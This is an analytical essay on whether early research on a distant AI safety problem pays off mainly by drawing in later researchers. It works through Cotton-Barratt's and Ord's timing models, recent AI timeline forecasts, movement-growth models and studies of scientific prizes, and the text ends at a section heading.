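# Is early work on a later AI problem valuable mainly for the attention it attracts?

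## The claim and where it comes from

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of the field deals with systems that companies already sell. Another part deals with systems nobody has built yet, which would match or exceed people at nearly everything. Some researchers fear that such systems could cause human extinction, and a danger of that size is called an existential risk. These systems may arrive decades after someone starts working on the problem and look nothing like the ones she prepared for, in which case it is unclear what her work was good for.

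In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) distinguished the soon problem, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, from the later problem, in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. He concluded that work on the later problem is "primarily useful by attracting attention and more work", and that the people who do it should shape it to a significant degree with that in mind.

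He wrote this at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford, in a report that mainly argues that the field may be neglecting the chance that AI comes soon. His reason is that only people already at work can deal with an early arrival, while many more will be around to deal with a late one. The sentence about attention is the second of four conclusions he drew from two simple models. He built the models to err in opposite directions and hesitated to take their output at face value. He also limited the conclusion to the later problem. He thought it less clear how the attention attracted by work on that problem compares with the direct usefulness of work on the problem of AI arriving soon.

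His sentence could mean three different things. The weakest claim is that attention is one benefit of early work. Hardly anyone would deny this, and a single researcher who entered the field because of a paper is enough to establish it. A stronger claim is that attention is the largest benefit, which requires estimating the value of both results and recruits on a common scale to defend. The third is that people should choose and shape their projects for the attention they will draw.

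Cotton-Barratt makes the comparison and the recommendation together, but neither follows from the other. Suppose a line of research is worth 10 units through its results and 30 through the people it draws in. If the only way to draw in more people is to pick showier questions, which would add 2 units of attention but lose 4 of results, the researchers should leave the project as it is, even though attention is the larger benefit. Now suppose results are worth 30 and attention 10, and one cheap workshop would double the attention. The organisers should hold the workshop, even though results remain the larger benefit. The right design depends on how much extra attention a change would bring and what would be given up to get it, and neither can be worked out from the totals.

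### Ord's argument about timing

Cotton-Barratt started from a 2014 essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Ord wrote it for the Global Priorities Project, a research group to which Cotton-Barratt also belonged. He asked when an hour of work against a distant risk does the most good. His answer starts from what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the less clearly people can see what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to address it.

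He imagined someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. It might turn out that AI was not the most pressing risk, or that she had picked the wrong part of it. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or regulation might have mattered more than technical research. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she could have waited until she knew more, and starting early exposed her to bad luck. So, other things being equal, an hour of work done later is worth more than an hour done early.

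However, Ord listed four effects that favour early work. Course setting means finding out whether a movement is heading in the right direction, and a correction does more good the earlier it comes. Self-improvement covers education, better organisation and political influence, which bring benefits in every remaining year, just as a degree does when taken at the start of a career. Growth means using labour now to have more later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought that movement building, in which recruits recruit others, could grow at double-digit percentages each year until it had reached the people most open to the cause. Serial depth concerns work whose stages must follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper. If safety research has many such stages, adding staff cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure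 of this effect, since the business examples he knew involved lead times of a couple of years at most.

The simpler idea behind the list, which carries over to Cotton-Barratt's claim, is that nearsightedness damages specific results far more than it damages general-purpose resources. People can redirect money, advocates and political influence to whatever the problem turns out to be, but they can't do the same with a theorem about the wrong kind of AI.

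Ord roughly estimated that specific research in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Labour that produces growth or corrects the course might be worth ten times as much as it would be later, and an early hour of movement building could yield a hundred later hours. These figures are judgements that he called "quite plausible" without giving data, so the hundredfold gap between a tenth and ten is not a finding. The figure of a hundred hours is at least consistent with the rest of the essay. He took most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040 (2050 among the most eminent of them). One hour grows to a hundred in 25 years at about 20% a year, or in 35 years at about 14%, and he had double-digit growth in mind. A movement may not be able to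 grow that fast for that long, and he himself expected a plateau. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may dilute its values or collapse.

Although the argument so far seems to imply that people should recruit instead of doing early research, Ord wrote that some specialist research might have to come early, both to find out whether the risk is credible at all and to give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. A movement whose subject stays abstract for too long would also struggle to raise money or hold together. But he regarded all of these reasons as instrumental. He thought early research was valuable for its effects on growth and direction.

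Cotton-Barratt's claim begins with that caveat. Saying that early work is mainly useful for attracting more work is close to trivial when the work is a recruitment drive, because attracting people is what a recruitment drive is for. The claim becomes interesting when applied to a technical paper whose author meant to solve something. Ord's large numbers are for movement building, and they carry over to research only if research is also a good way of drawing people in. The 2014 essay makes a plausible suggestion on this point but gives no evidence.

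One reader who commented on the essay argued for the premise. He wrote that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. If he was right, early papers might recruit fewer people than a campaign would, but better ones. He also made two points that fit less well with Ord's argument. The first was that concrete attempts teach things that no amount of planning would, which suggests that early work can partly cure nearsightedness. If a researcher spends two years on a bad approach and publishes the reasons it failed, her findings help everyone see the problem more clearly, even if they attract no recruits. The second was that somebody eventually has to do the work. Recruiting alone doesn't solve the problem, so some recruits must produce results that matter for their content.

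### Direct value and attention value

The direct value of a piece of work is how much its results help when someone has to solve the problem. Its attention value is how much it helps by getting other people to work on the problem, fund it or make policy on it.

Ord's essay has both direct value and attention value. Its direct value lies in the five effects, which a funder could use to divide a budget regardless of who else had read them. Years later a contributor to a newsletter for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good they can) recommended the essay because it kept coming up in conversations about planning for AI, so the content was still of some use. Its attention value is easiest to see in the work that followed. Ord ended by suggesting that quantitative models might bring big gains, and by the next year Cotton-Barratt had built two such models.

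Early work can have attention value without direct value, or direct value without attention value. If Ord had been wrong about all five effects, his work would have lost its direct value, but it might still have had attention value by leading Cotton-Barratt to build his models to refute it. An essay that nobody read until a funder needed it in 2040 would have only direct value.

Course setting is harder to classify. When a paper persuades researchers already in the field to drop one question for another, it changes what they do, which sounds like attention. But the change helps only if the paper's content is right, and a wrong argument can attract just as much attention. To that extent the value of course setting depends on results, which is a reason for caution about any claim that early work matters mainly for the attention it attracts.

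### What "later" means at the end of 2026

Cotton-Barratt called his 20-year line somewhat arbitrary and said he put it where he thought the sensible strategies start to differ. The line fell in 2035 when he wrote in 2015, and it falls in 2046 if counted from the end of 2026. A scenario in which human-level AI arrives in 2040 has therefore moved from the later problem to the soon problem, even if nobody has changed a forecast.

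Many people have changed their forecasts, some within the last few weeks. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their group, the AI Futures Project, had earlier published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.

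Their main new evidence was a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress roughly twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't easily judge how far to trust these figures because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

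The forecasters' record is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one of their dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their views had barely changed. Less than three months later, their forecast jumped to 2027, after a speed-up that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revision is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark charts imply, and that the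 gap is widening.

The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave much later dates. Its median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050 and its median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of prediction, at 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. AGI here meant AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is a demanding definition, so some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different milestones. Some may also come from error by the panel. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while experts had underestimated it less. The panel also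 answered before METR's report appeared.

Ord argues in the essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that each person's forecast should be this widely spread. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and most of them hold wide distributions themselves. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he still thought such AI was probably a decade away.

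Ord wants governments and universities to hedge more against an early arrival of transformative AI. But he suspects that people already in the field are betting on an early arrival rather than hedging against it, and so underrate work that needs five years or more to have an effect. He estimates that a book takes about five years, and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, a small loss compared with how much projects differ in value. His list of slow projects also includes founding a research field and training students. He keeps meeting people who say that his book *The Precipice* moved them to work on the largest risks. When Allan Dafoe spoke to him about "AI governance" ten years ago, he did not know what the phrase meant, and hundreds of people now work in the field. These are a participant's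 recollections, and they don't show what those people would have done otherwise. On the other side, Ord notes that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work done today.

The 2015 claim depends heavily on the choice of forecast. At growth of 20% a year, the rate at which Ord's early hour became a hundred over 25 years, an hour of movement building at the end of 2026 becomes about eighty hours by 2050 (the expert panel's median) and about nine by 2038 (Ord's own). By the end of 2027 it becomes only 1.2 hours, which hardly justifies the effort. Nearsightedness also matters less over shorter periods, since a researcher can see one year ahead much better than twenty-five, so direct work becomes more valuable relative to attracting attention. Under the AI Futures forecast, there is almost no later problem left to work on. The panel's forecast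 leaves about 24 years, nearly as long as the shorter of the two horizons Ord considered in 2014.

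## The calculation that supports the claim

Cotton-Barratt's two models both compare a little extra work on the soon problem with the same amount on the later problem. The direct-value model counts only direct value, and the growth model counts only attention value. Both make the same assumption about how the chance of solving a hard problem rises with the work put into it.

### Logarithmic returns

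Nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, even to within a factor of ten. In an earlier post on problems like this, Cotton-Barratt proposed treating the difficulty as a threshold. People solve the problem once they have put in that much work, and until then they have nothing. They don't know where the threshold is, but suppose it is equally likely to lie in each order of magnitude between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. The chance that they will have solved the problem after a total amount of work z is then

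log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, each doubling of total work adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, whether the total goes from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 100,000 to 200,000. But the second doubling takes a hundred times as much work, so each researcher-year adds a hundredth as much. In general, an extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/z, where z is the total work done so far. This pattern is called logarithmic returns.

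Real beliefs about difficulty are never this flat. Cotton-Barratt recommended the approximation for problems so obscure that no tenfold range of difficulty holds more than about 30% of the probability. It fails when people know more than that, for example that a project needs at least 1,000 units of routine work. No smaller amount can finish such a project, so returns around that point are far from logarithmic. The 1/z pattern doesn't depend on one particular curve, however, since he also derived it from a Pareto distribution, a standard choice for quantities whose scale is unknown.

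In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt made a similar argument for whole research fields. If a field contains many problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude, and the harder ones are no more valuable than the easier ones, each doubling of work should yield about as much as the last. His own spreadsheet examples didn't always fit this pattern. In one, he took 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and assumed people worked on all of them in parallel. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work would halve as total work rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, but in this example it fell only by a factor of 1.4. He also expected the approximation to break down near the beginning and end of a field. The beginning is less of a concern here, because the direct-value model depends on the value of an extra unit at the total reached by the deadline, which may be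 far above today's.

Effective altruists now routinely assume logarithmic returns when they compare causes. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, for instance, assumes that each doubling of resources solves a similar fraction of a problem. But wide use isn't evidence that the assumption is true. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that one gets the logarithm only by assuming that a problem's importance and tractability stay the same however much people have already spent on it.

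### The two formulas

For each problem, the sooner one and the later one, let p be the probability of facing it. Let r be the total work that people will have done on it by the deadline, adjusted for relevance. Let n be the relevance of a unit of work done now, so that n = 0.3 means a year of work today is worth 0.3 years of work done when AI has nearly arrived.

A unit of work today therefore adds n to a total of r. Under logarithmic returns, this raises the chance of success in proportion to n/r, and the increase matters only if the problem comes up. So in the direct-value model

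direct value is proportional to p·n / r

This holds only if work today has no effect on how much work others do. Cotton-Barratt called that assumption "particularly questionable" and went to the opposite extreme in the growth model. There the total work ever done on a problem grows exponentially, driven by the attention and work the field has already received, and it keeps growing until the deadline. Someone who makes the total 1% larger today makes it 1% larger at every later date. Under logarithmic returns an extra 1% is worth the same whatever the total, so it no longer matters when the deadline falls. If h is the work done so far, one more unit raises it by a fraction 1/h, and

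attention value is proportional to p / h

Nearsightedness has no place in this formula, since the people whom a misguided paper draws in can move on to better questions.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate each quantity for one problem relative to the other. He collected eight estimates of the probability ratio after a discussion, and five estimates of each of the other ratios without a discussion.

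| Quantity | Ratio | Estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of facing the problem (p) | soon to later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of work done now (n) | soon to later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| All work before the deadline (r) | later to soon | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far (h) | later to soon | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

With median values, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem is about three times as valuable for its results as extra work on the later one. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so by that measure extra work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable.

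These are a few colleagues' guesses, and they differ widely. Taking the lowest estimate of every ratio gives 0.12 for direct value and 0.17 for attention value, while taking the highest gives 153 and 17. Perhaps nobody held all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the answer. The median probability ratio of 0.22 also gives the soon problem less than a fifth of the total probability, which looks low beside most forecasts made in 2026. If the two problems were equally likely and nothing else changed, the results would favor soon work on both measures, with 15 for direct value and 3 for attention value.

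### Comparing attention with results

Neither ratio compares attention with results for the same piece of work. They show that work on the later problem does worse on results and better on attention than work on the soon problem, but its results could still be worth more than the attention it attracts. Suppose an hour on the later problem has a direct value of 100 and an attention value of 10, while an hour on the soon problem has a direct value of 330 and an attention value of 6.6. These figures match both of Cotton-Barratt's median results, yet the later work is useful mainly for its results.

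The comparison he needed follows from his formulas by division. It is a derivation made here, and he did not publish it:

attention value / direct value = (p / h) / (p·n / r) = r / (n·h)

The probability of facing the problem, p, cancels, so the claim about attention does not depend on its outdated value. A constant in Cotton-Barratt's appendix, which reflects how many orders of magnitude the difficulty might span, also cancels. He left it out of the simple models because it should rarely differ between two problems by more than a factor of two, but a factor of two in favour of the soon problem would have raised his 0.66 to 1.3.

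If past work was about as relevant as today's, n·h is the useful work that exists now, and the remaining ratio is the final total of useful work divided by that amount. In a field that will grow a hundredfold, attention is worth a hundred times as much as results. The ratio can't fall below 1, since the final total includes the work already done.

Using the medians, r/(n·h) is five times larger for the later problem than for the soon one. The later problem will receive ten times as much work in total, and today's work on it is less relevant by a factor of 1.5. Both differences raise the ratio, which favours attention. The later problem has also already received three times as much work, which lowers the ratio, so the overall factor is 10 × 1.5 / 3 = 5.

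So the derivation supports Cotton-Barratt's sentence more directly than his own ratios do, if the growth model is right. But it also supports a broader claim than he wanted to make. If r/(n·h) can't be less than 1, attention is worth more than results for the soon problem too, just by a smaller factor, and the growth model alone gives no reason to limit the claim to later work. Any such limit has to come from the ways real fields don't grow as the model requires.

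### How much growth the claim needs

The growth model's least plausible assumption is that a field 1% larger today stays 1% larger until the deadline. We can replace it with a variable, the elasticity of later work, e, which is the percentage by which all work done before the deadline rises when the work done so far rises by 1%. This rise is best measured by counting only the work that other people add in response, which keeps attention separate from results. The elasticity is then 0 in the direct-value model and just under 1 in the growth model.

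One extra unit of work raises the existing stock by 1/h and, through the people it draws in, the final total by e/h. Attention value becomes proportional to p·e/h, and it exceeds direct value when

e > n·h / r

The numbers in these two examples are invented. A young field has had 100 researcher-years of work, with 10,000 expected by the deadline and a relevance of 0.3. The break-even elasticity is 0.3 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.003, so attention is the larger source of value if 1% more work today raises the final total by more than 0.003%. For an older field with 3,000 researcher-years of work so far, 15,000 expected by the deadline and a relevance of 0.5, the break-even elasticity is 0.5 × 3,000 / 15,000 = 0.1, over thirty times higher.

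The claim is easier to refute than the figure of 0.003% suggests. One researcher-year is 1% of all the work done so far in the young field, and 0.003% of 10,000 researcher-years is 0.3 of a year. For the claim to hold, a year of work must therefore draw in more than 0.3 of a year of useful later work in the young field, and more than half a year in the older one. Attention is the larger benefit whenever a project draws in more useful work than it contributes. Some papers surely meet this condition, though many go unread and surely don't. Estimating the average requires measured effects on researcher entry, which neither model includes.

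The elasticity e also falls when a field grows for reasons unrelated to early work. If half of the later work would have happened anyway because AI became impressive or frightening, only the other half can scale with what early researchers did, so e can't be much more than 0.5. That would still be far above break-even in the young field, where outside growth would overturn the claim only if it accounted for nearly all of the later work.

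### What a ceiling does

A field can also run out of people to recruit. Suppose its yearly output grows at a continuously compounded rate g until it reaches a plateau, then stays there until the deadline. At g = 0.25, growing by 1% takes 0.04 years, or about two weeks, so making the field 1% bigger today means it reaches the plateau about two weeks early. By the deadline, it has gained only about two weeks of work at the plateau rate, because its yearly output at the plateau is the same as it would have been anyway.

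Let T be the total work done before the deadline divided by the yearly work at the plateau. The gain from a 1% increase is 0.01/g plateau-years out of T, which makes the elasticity roughly

e = 1 / (g·T)

With g = 0.25 and T = 20, e is 0.2, a fifth of what it would be if growth never stopped. This is still more than sixty times the young field's break-even value, and at first appears to be twice the older field's.

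But the formula works only for a field well below its ceiling. With a total of 15,000 researcher-years and T = 20, the older field's ceiling is 750 a year. It has a base of 3,000 and grows by 25% a year, so it is already doing 750. Extra work therefore attracts no new researchers, and its only value is in its results. A more exact formula, e = 1/(g·T) − h/r, subtracts the share of the work already done. It gives 0.19 for the young field and zero for the older one.

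An elasticity of 0.19 is also a much stronger assumption than it looks, because it implies that one extra researcher-year in the young field today eventually draws in 19 more. Without a ceiling, it would draw in about 100. If 19 seems too high for a typical technical paper, then either self-driven growth is slower than 25% a year or most of the growth comes from outside.

Uncertainty about the final size of the field also favours results. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the calculation should use the average of 1/r, because direct value depends on 1/r. Suppose the total will be either 1,000 or 100,000 researcher-years, with equal probability. The average total is 50,500, but the average of 1/r is the same as if the total were known to be about 1,980. Direct value is therefore about 25 times what the average total would suggest. Early results are worth most if few other people work on the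 problem, a scenario that a single optimistic projection of the field's growth leaves out.

### Returns that are not logarithmic

In his appendix, Cotton-Barratt warned that his conclusions could change substantially if returns diminished at a different rate from the logarithmic one he assumed. The choice between soon and later work does depend on this rate. Suppose an extra unit of work is worth 1/r^η, so that η = 1 gives logarithmic returns and a higher η makes returns diminish faster. At the median estimates, with η = 2, soon work has 33 times the direct value of later work and 6.6 times the attention value. With η = 0.5, the two have about equal direct value, and later work has nearly five times the attention value.

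However, in each of these cases, the result for direct value is still five times the result for attention value, because both benefits work by raising the same total. An extra unit contributes n through its own relevance and e·r/h through the people it draws in. The shape of the returns curve multiplies both by the same amount, so it cancels out of the comparison for a given deadline and final total. When the total is uncertain, the shape matters again, because it determines how much weight the small-field scenario gets. Rejecting logarithmic returns therefore does not by itself undermine the claim that later work is useful mainly for attention.

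A better objection is that the two kinds of contribution might not add to the same total. The models treat a year of early work and a year of later work as interchangeable once they have adjusted for relevance. If safety research has the serial depth that Ord worried about, they aren't interchangeable, and n would have to be far above 1 for the early stages. The formulas don't rule this out. The five estimates of n compare soon work with later work but don't give the absolute size of soon work.

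### Whether the two problems are separate

In the growth model, work on the soon problem and work on the later problem also grow independently. Cotton-Barratt thought this was unrealistic but wasn't sure which way it shifted the answer. A reader who commented on his forum post announcing the paper, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, suggested one direction, since funding research on the soon problem could create an environment that also produces more and better research on the later problem. The same reader doubted that anyone could reliably tell the two kinds of work apart. When asked a similar question about what work on the soon problem would look like, Cotton-Barratt suggested candidates such as containment mechanisms and high-quality data sets of human values, but admitted that all of them might turn out to be useless.

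To estimate the effect of such a spillover, suppose a unit of soon work also draws in a fraction s of the later-problem work that a unit of later work would draw in. On the medians, the ratio of soon work's attention value to later work's rises from 0.66 to 0.66 + s, so soon work has the higher attention value once s exceeds about a third. If later work also draws in soon-problem work to the same degree, later work keeps a smaller lead. At s = 0.5 in both directions, the ratio is 0.87.

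Preparing for AI that arrives soon plausibly helps with AI that arrives later more than the reverse. If AI doesn't arrive within 20 years, the people who prepared for an early arrival will still be around, with two decades of experience, whereas someone who spent those years on a distant form of AI may have little to offer if it arrives early in another form. This weakens the practical advice, though it doesn't make results the main benefit of later work. A funder who wants a large field in 2050 might do as well by paying for work on systems that exist in 2027.

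### When recruiting has to stop

In a follow-up paper a few months later, *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) called it obvious that movement building cannot always be better than direct work. His earlier formulas are consistent with this, because attention has value only through r, which counts work on the problem itself. If everyone a paper attracts does nothing except attract others, the paper adds nothing to r.

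The formulas also show roughly when the direct value of work overtakes the value of the attention it attracts. If all work is fully relevant (n = 1) and the field grows exponentially until the deadline, an extra unit of work attracts exactly one further unit when half of the final total has been done. At 25% a year the field doubles in about 2.8 years, so attention remains the larger benefit until fewer than three years are left.

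With a ceiling, the tipping point comes much sooner. Attention and results become equally valuable when the field reaches half of its plateau rate. The young field, with its 100 researcher-years and a plateau of 500 a year, gets there after about nine years. It takes about 28 years to accumulate its 10,000, so for the last 19 the typical piece of work is worth more for its results than for the attention it attracts. At the tipping point the deadline is still almost two decades away, so the problem only just counts as "soon" by Cotton-Barratt's definition. The claim may therefore hold for the first decade of a small field but already be false for a larger field facing the same distant problem.

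### Later models of growth and direct spending

Two groups have since built more elaborate models of the same choice. Sempere and Trammell (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, modeled a social movement with members and money. The movement can put both into direct work or recruitment, and can invest any money it doesn't spend. Members leave or die at a steady rate. The movement's goal is to do as much good as possible over an unlimited future, with diminishing returns described by the same η as above.

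They found that a movement settles at a constant size if it is patient, meaning that its discount rate is low enough relative to its investment returns. Its spending keeps growing, and almost all of it eventually goes either to recruitment, a state they called "Ponzi-esque", or to direct work. Which one depends on whether money substitutes for people better in recruitment or in direct work.

*Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere 2021), a draft of the underlying paper, derives a simple test for how the movement should use its members in the long run, assuming that wages keep up with productivity. The test subtracts the discount rate from the return on investments and divides the difference by η. If the result is higher than the movement's growth rate without deliberate recruiting, nearly everyone should end up in direct work. With a 6% return, a 0.5% discount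 rate and η = 1.1, the result is 5%, so the movement would have to grow by more than 5% a year on its own for recruitment to become its members' main work. According to a note in the draft, Trammell strongly suspected that this growth rate was negative, because more members leave than join unprompted, and that the movement should then basically concentrate on direct work.

The test describes a limit that a movement approaches over unlimited time, so it is weaker evidence against Cotton-Barratt's claim than it first appears. Another result in the same draft, about how a movement should start, supports the claim. A movement that starts out too poor to afford the ideal plan, and can't borrow, should first grow rapidly by spending nearly all of its capital on recruitment. Sempere tentatively suggested that recruitment might return 10% a year at first and less as spending rises, until it does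 no better than ordinary investments. Recruiting first and doing direct work later is also the best order in the plateau calculation, although Sempere's model has no deadline.

Sempere acknowledged in the comments on *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* that the movement's constant size comes from the recruitment function. In his toy version, the number of recruits each year rises only with the logarithm of the number of recruiters, however much money they have. If 5% of members leave each year, the movement stops growing at about 90 people. With a milder form of diminishing returns, in which money can always buy more recruits, it could grow forever. Sempere thought it would take history and data to determine which is right. The ceiling on the movement's size, which greatly limits attention value, is therefore an assumption in his model too.

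More importantly for the 2015 claim, the model has no link from direct work to recruitment. One commenter proposed adding it because a movement attracts more people when they see it doing valuable things. Sempere replied that this would raise the value of direct work compared with everything else. Another commenter thought the link hardly needed modelling, since for most projects either the recruitment effect or the direct effect will dominate, and one can classify each project by its dominant effect. But Cotton-Barratt's claim is about this link. If technical research is an efficient way to recruit people, a movement can follow the advice to grow first by doing research. We can't tell whether it should from a model in which recruiters and researchers are different people.

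*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model built specifically for AI safety, in which a single funder divides its money each year between research, influence over AI developers and savings to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. The model replaces logarithmic returns with an S-shaped curve, on which extra preparation helps most in the middle. In most scenarios the funder should spend between 5 and 35% of its capital a year, whereas actual spending was at most 3%. Both the highest and the lowest rates occur when safety is hard, the highest with a median AGI date of 2030 and the lowest with a median of 2050. A follow-up two months later, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), estimated that a funder gains 40% by correcting a mistaken belief that AGI will arrive in the medium term,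 and 20% by correcting a mistaken belief that it will arrive soon.

The best schedules split the money about equally between research and influence. These categories don't match results and attention, so the split doesn't show which of those is more valuable. The stock of research includes skilled researchers as well as knowledge, and influence includes spreading ideas about AI risk.

The attention effect appears instead in one parameter, α, which determines whether existing research makes further research cheaper or more expensive. Attracting talent to a developed field makes it cheaper. Having more to read before one can contribute, or needing to solve a few bottleneck problems, makes it more expensive. For any fixed schedule of later spending, and ignoring research that goes out of date, their equation implies that one extra unit of research today becomes (R/R₀)^α extra units by the deadline,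 where R₀ is the stock of research now and R is the stock at the end. If the stock grows a hundredfold, the extra unit remains one unit when α = 0, becomes ten when α = 0.5, and becomes a hundred when α = 1, as in Cotton-Barratt's growth model. A negative α shrinks it, to a tenth of a unit when α = −0.5.

Cook and Corlouer set α to zero because they couldn't tell which effects were stronger. Their 90% interval ran from −1.5 to 1, so one unit could become anything from a thousandth of a unit to a hundred units. Cook supplied the estimates and admitted spending as little as five minutes on some of them.

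Their estimate of how fast research goes out of date also favours direct value. They guessed that 1 to 30% of the language-model research of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. That is a loss of about 4 to 16% a year over 28 years, but they used 3%, which leaves 43% useful. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, their guess means n is between 0.01 and 0.3, so the relevance of 0.3 for the young field above is at the optimistic end. If n is 0.01, attention would be worth more than the direct contribution once a researcher-year drew in four days of useful later work.

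Cook and Corlouer's model includes only research that the funder pays for. They considered the omission of outside research the model's biggest weakness, especially for people who expect AGI late. They reasoned that if outsiders do little, leaving them out does no harm, and if outsiders do a great deal, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The funder's task might then be to get outsiders to go from doing little to doing a great deal. Cotton-Barratt recommends the same thing, but the model can't be used to evaluate this recommendation because the funder in it has no way of causing outsiders to do more.

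## How early work draws in other researchers

A paper has attention value only if it causes someone else to work on the problem. Before a researcher does that, she has to hear of the problem and believe that working on it won't damage her standing with colleagues. She also needs funding and a question that her skills and tools can answer. Early work can help meet any of these conditions, and many problems fail to attract researchers because one of them is unmet. Economists and sociologists have measured parts of this process, mostly in medicine, where public databases record who published what and who paid for it.

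### Visibility

Scientific prizes are a convenient way to test the effect of visibility because they draw attention to a subject on a known date without adding any research. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) linked 405 prizes awarded between 1970 and 2007 to 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They counted a topic as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it. They matched each prizewinning topic with five topics from the same discipline that had grown at the same pace in each of the ten years before the prize, using six measures that included papers, citations and newcomers.

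The prizewinning topics pulled ahead of the matched topics within a year, and the gap was still widening a decade later. By then they produced 40% more papers a year than the matched topics. They also gained 37% more newcomers and 47% more star scientists, meaning people among the most cited 5% of their discipline. Almost half of the newcomers had never published before.

Jin and colleagues describe the link as statistical, not causal. Suppose a laboratory invents a powerful new method, a jury honours it the following year, and researchers flock to the topic because of the method. The matched topics have no such method, so the growth would look like an effect of the prize even if nobody had noticed the prize. The topics and their matches grew identically for ten years before the prize, but that doesn't rule this out, because the jury may know something that can't be seen in past growth. Topics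 also grew faster after prizes for recent work, which would be expected either if prizes attract people or if juries are good at spotting breakthroughs. The average also covers a lot of variation, since only 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their own matches.

Another study of prizes found an effect in the opposite direction. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research, appoints mid-career scientists as investigators, which is a major honour. In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart studied how the appointments of 393 of these scientists affected other people's papers on similar subjects. For each paper a winner had published in the two years before the appointment, they used a text-matching algorithm to find an average of 27 similar older papers. They then paired each older paper with an unrelated one picked at random from the same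 journal issue.

Before the appointment, citations to the neighbours and to the comparison papers followed nearly the same trend. Afterwards, the neighbours' citation rate fell by about 7% relative to the comparison papers and did not recover. The missing citations probably didn't all go to the winner, because *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) studied the same appointments and found only a small, short-lived rise in citations to the winners' own earlier papers. Reschke and colleagues think that other scientists ceded the area to the winner. The loss of citations from papers in the immediate area was more than 2.5 times the loss from papers outside it, and the papers that still cited the neighbours shared fewer keywords with them.

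Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. One counts papers and people in topics broad enough to have their own Wikipedia page, while the other counts citations to existing papers in areas of perhaps a hundred articles. A young scientist might move into a broad topic because of a prize and still avoid the winner's exact approach. The number of newcomers is the better measure of a field's growth, but the study that counts them isolates the effect of a prize less convincingly.

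The result from *Status Spillovers* most relevant to early work is an exception to its main finding. In the 20 to 30% of areas with the fewest citations or the least prominent journals, the effect was reversed, and the neighbours gained citations after the appointment. The likely explanation is that researchers already trust the work in an established area, whereas in an obscure one they take a prize for one member as a sign that the others' work is sound too. So recognition may help a new field and do nothing for an old one, or even hurt it. However, these areas were obscure only by the standards of American medical research, and they already had papers to cite and a member eminent enough to win.

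### Respectability

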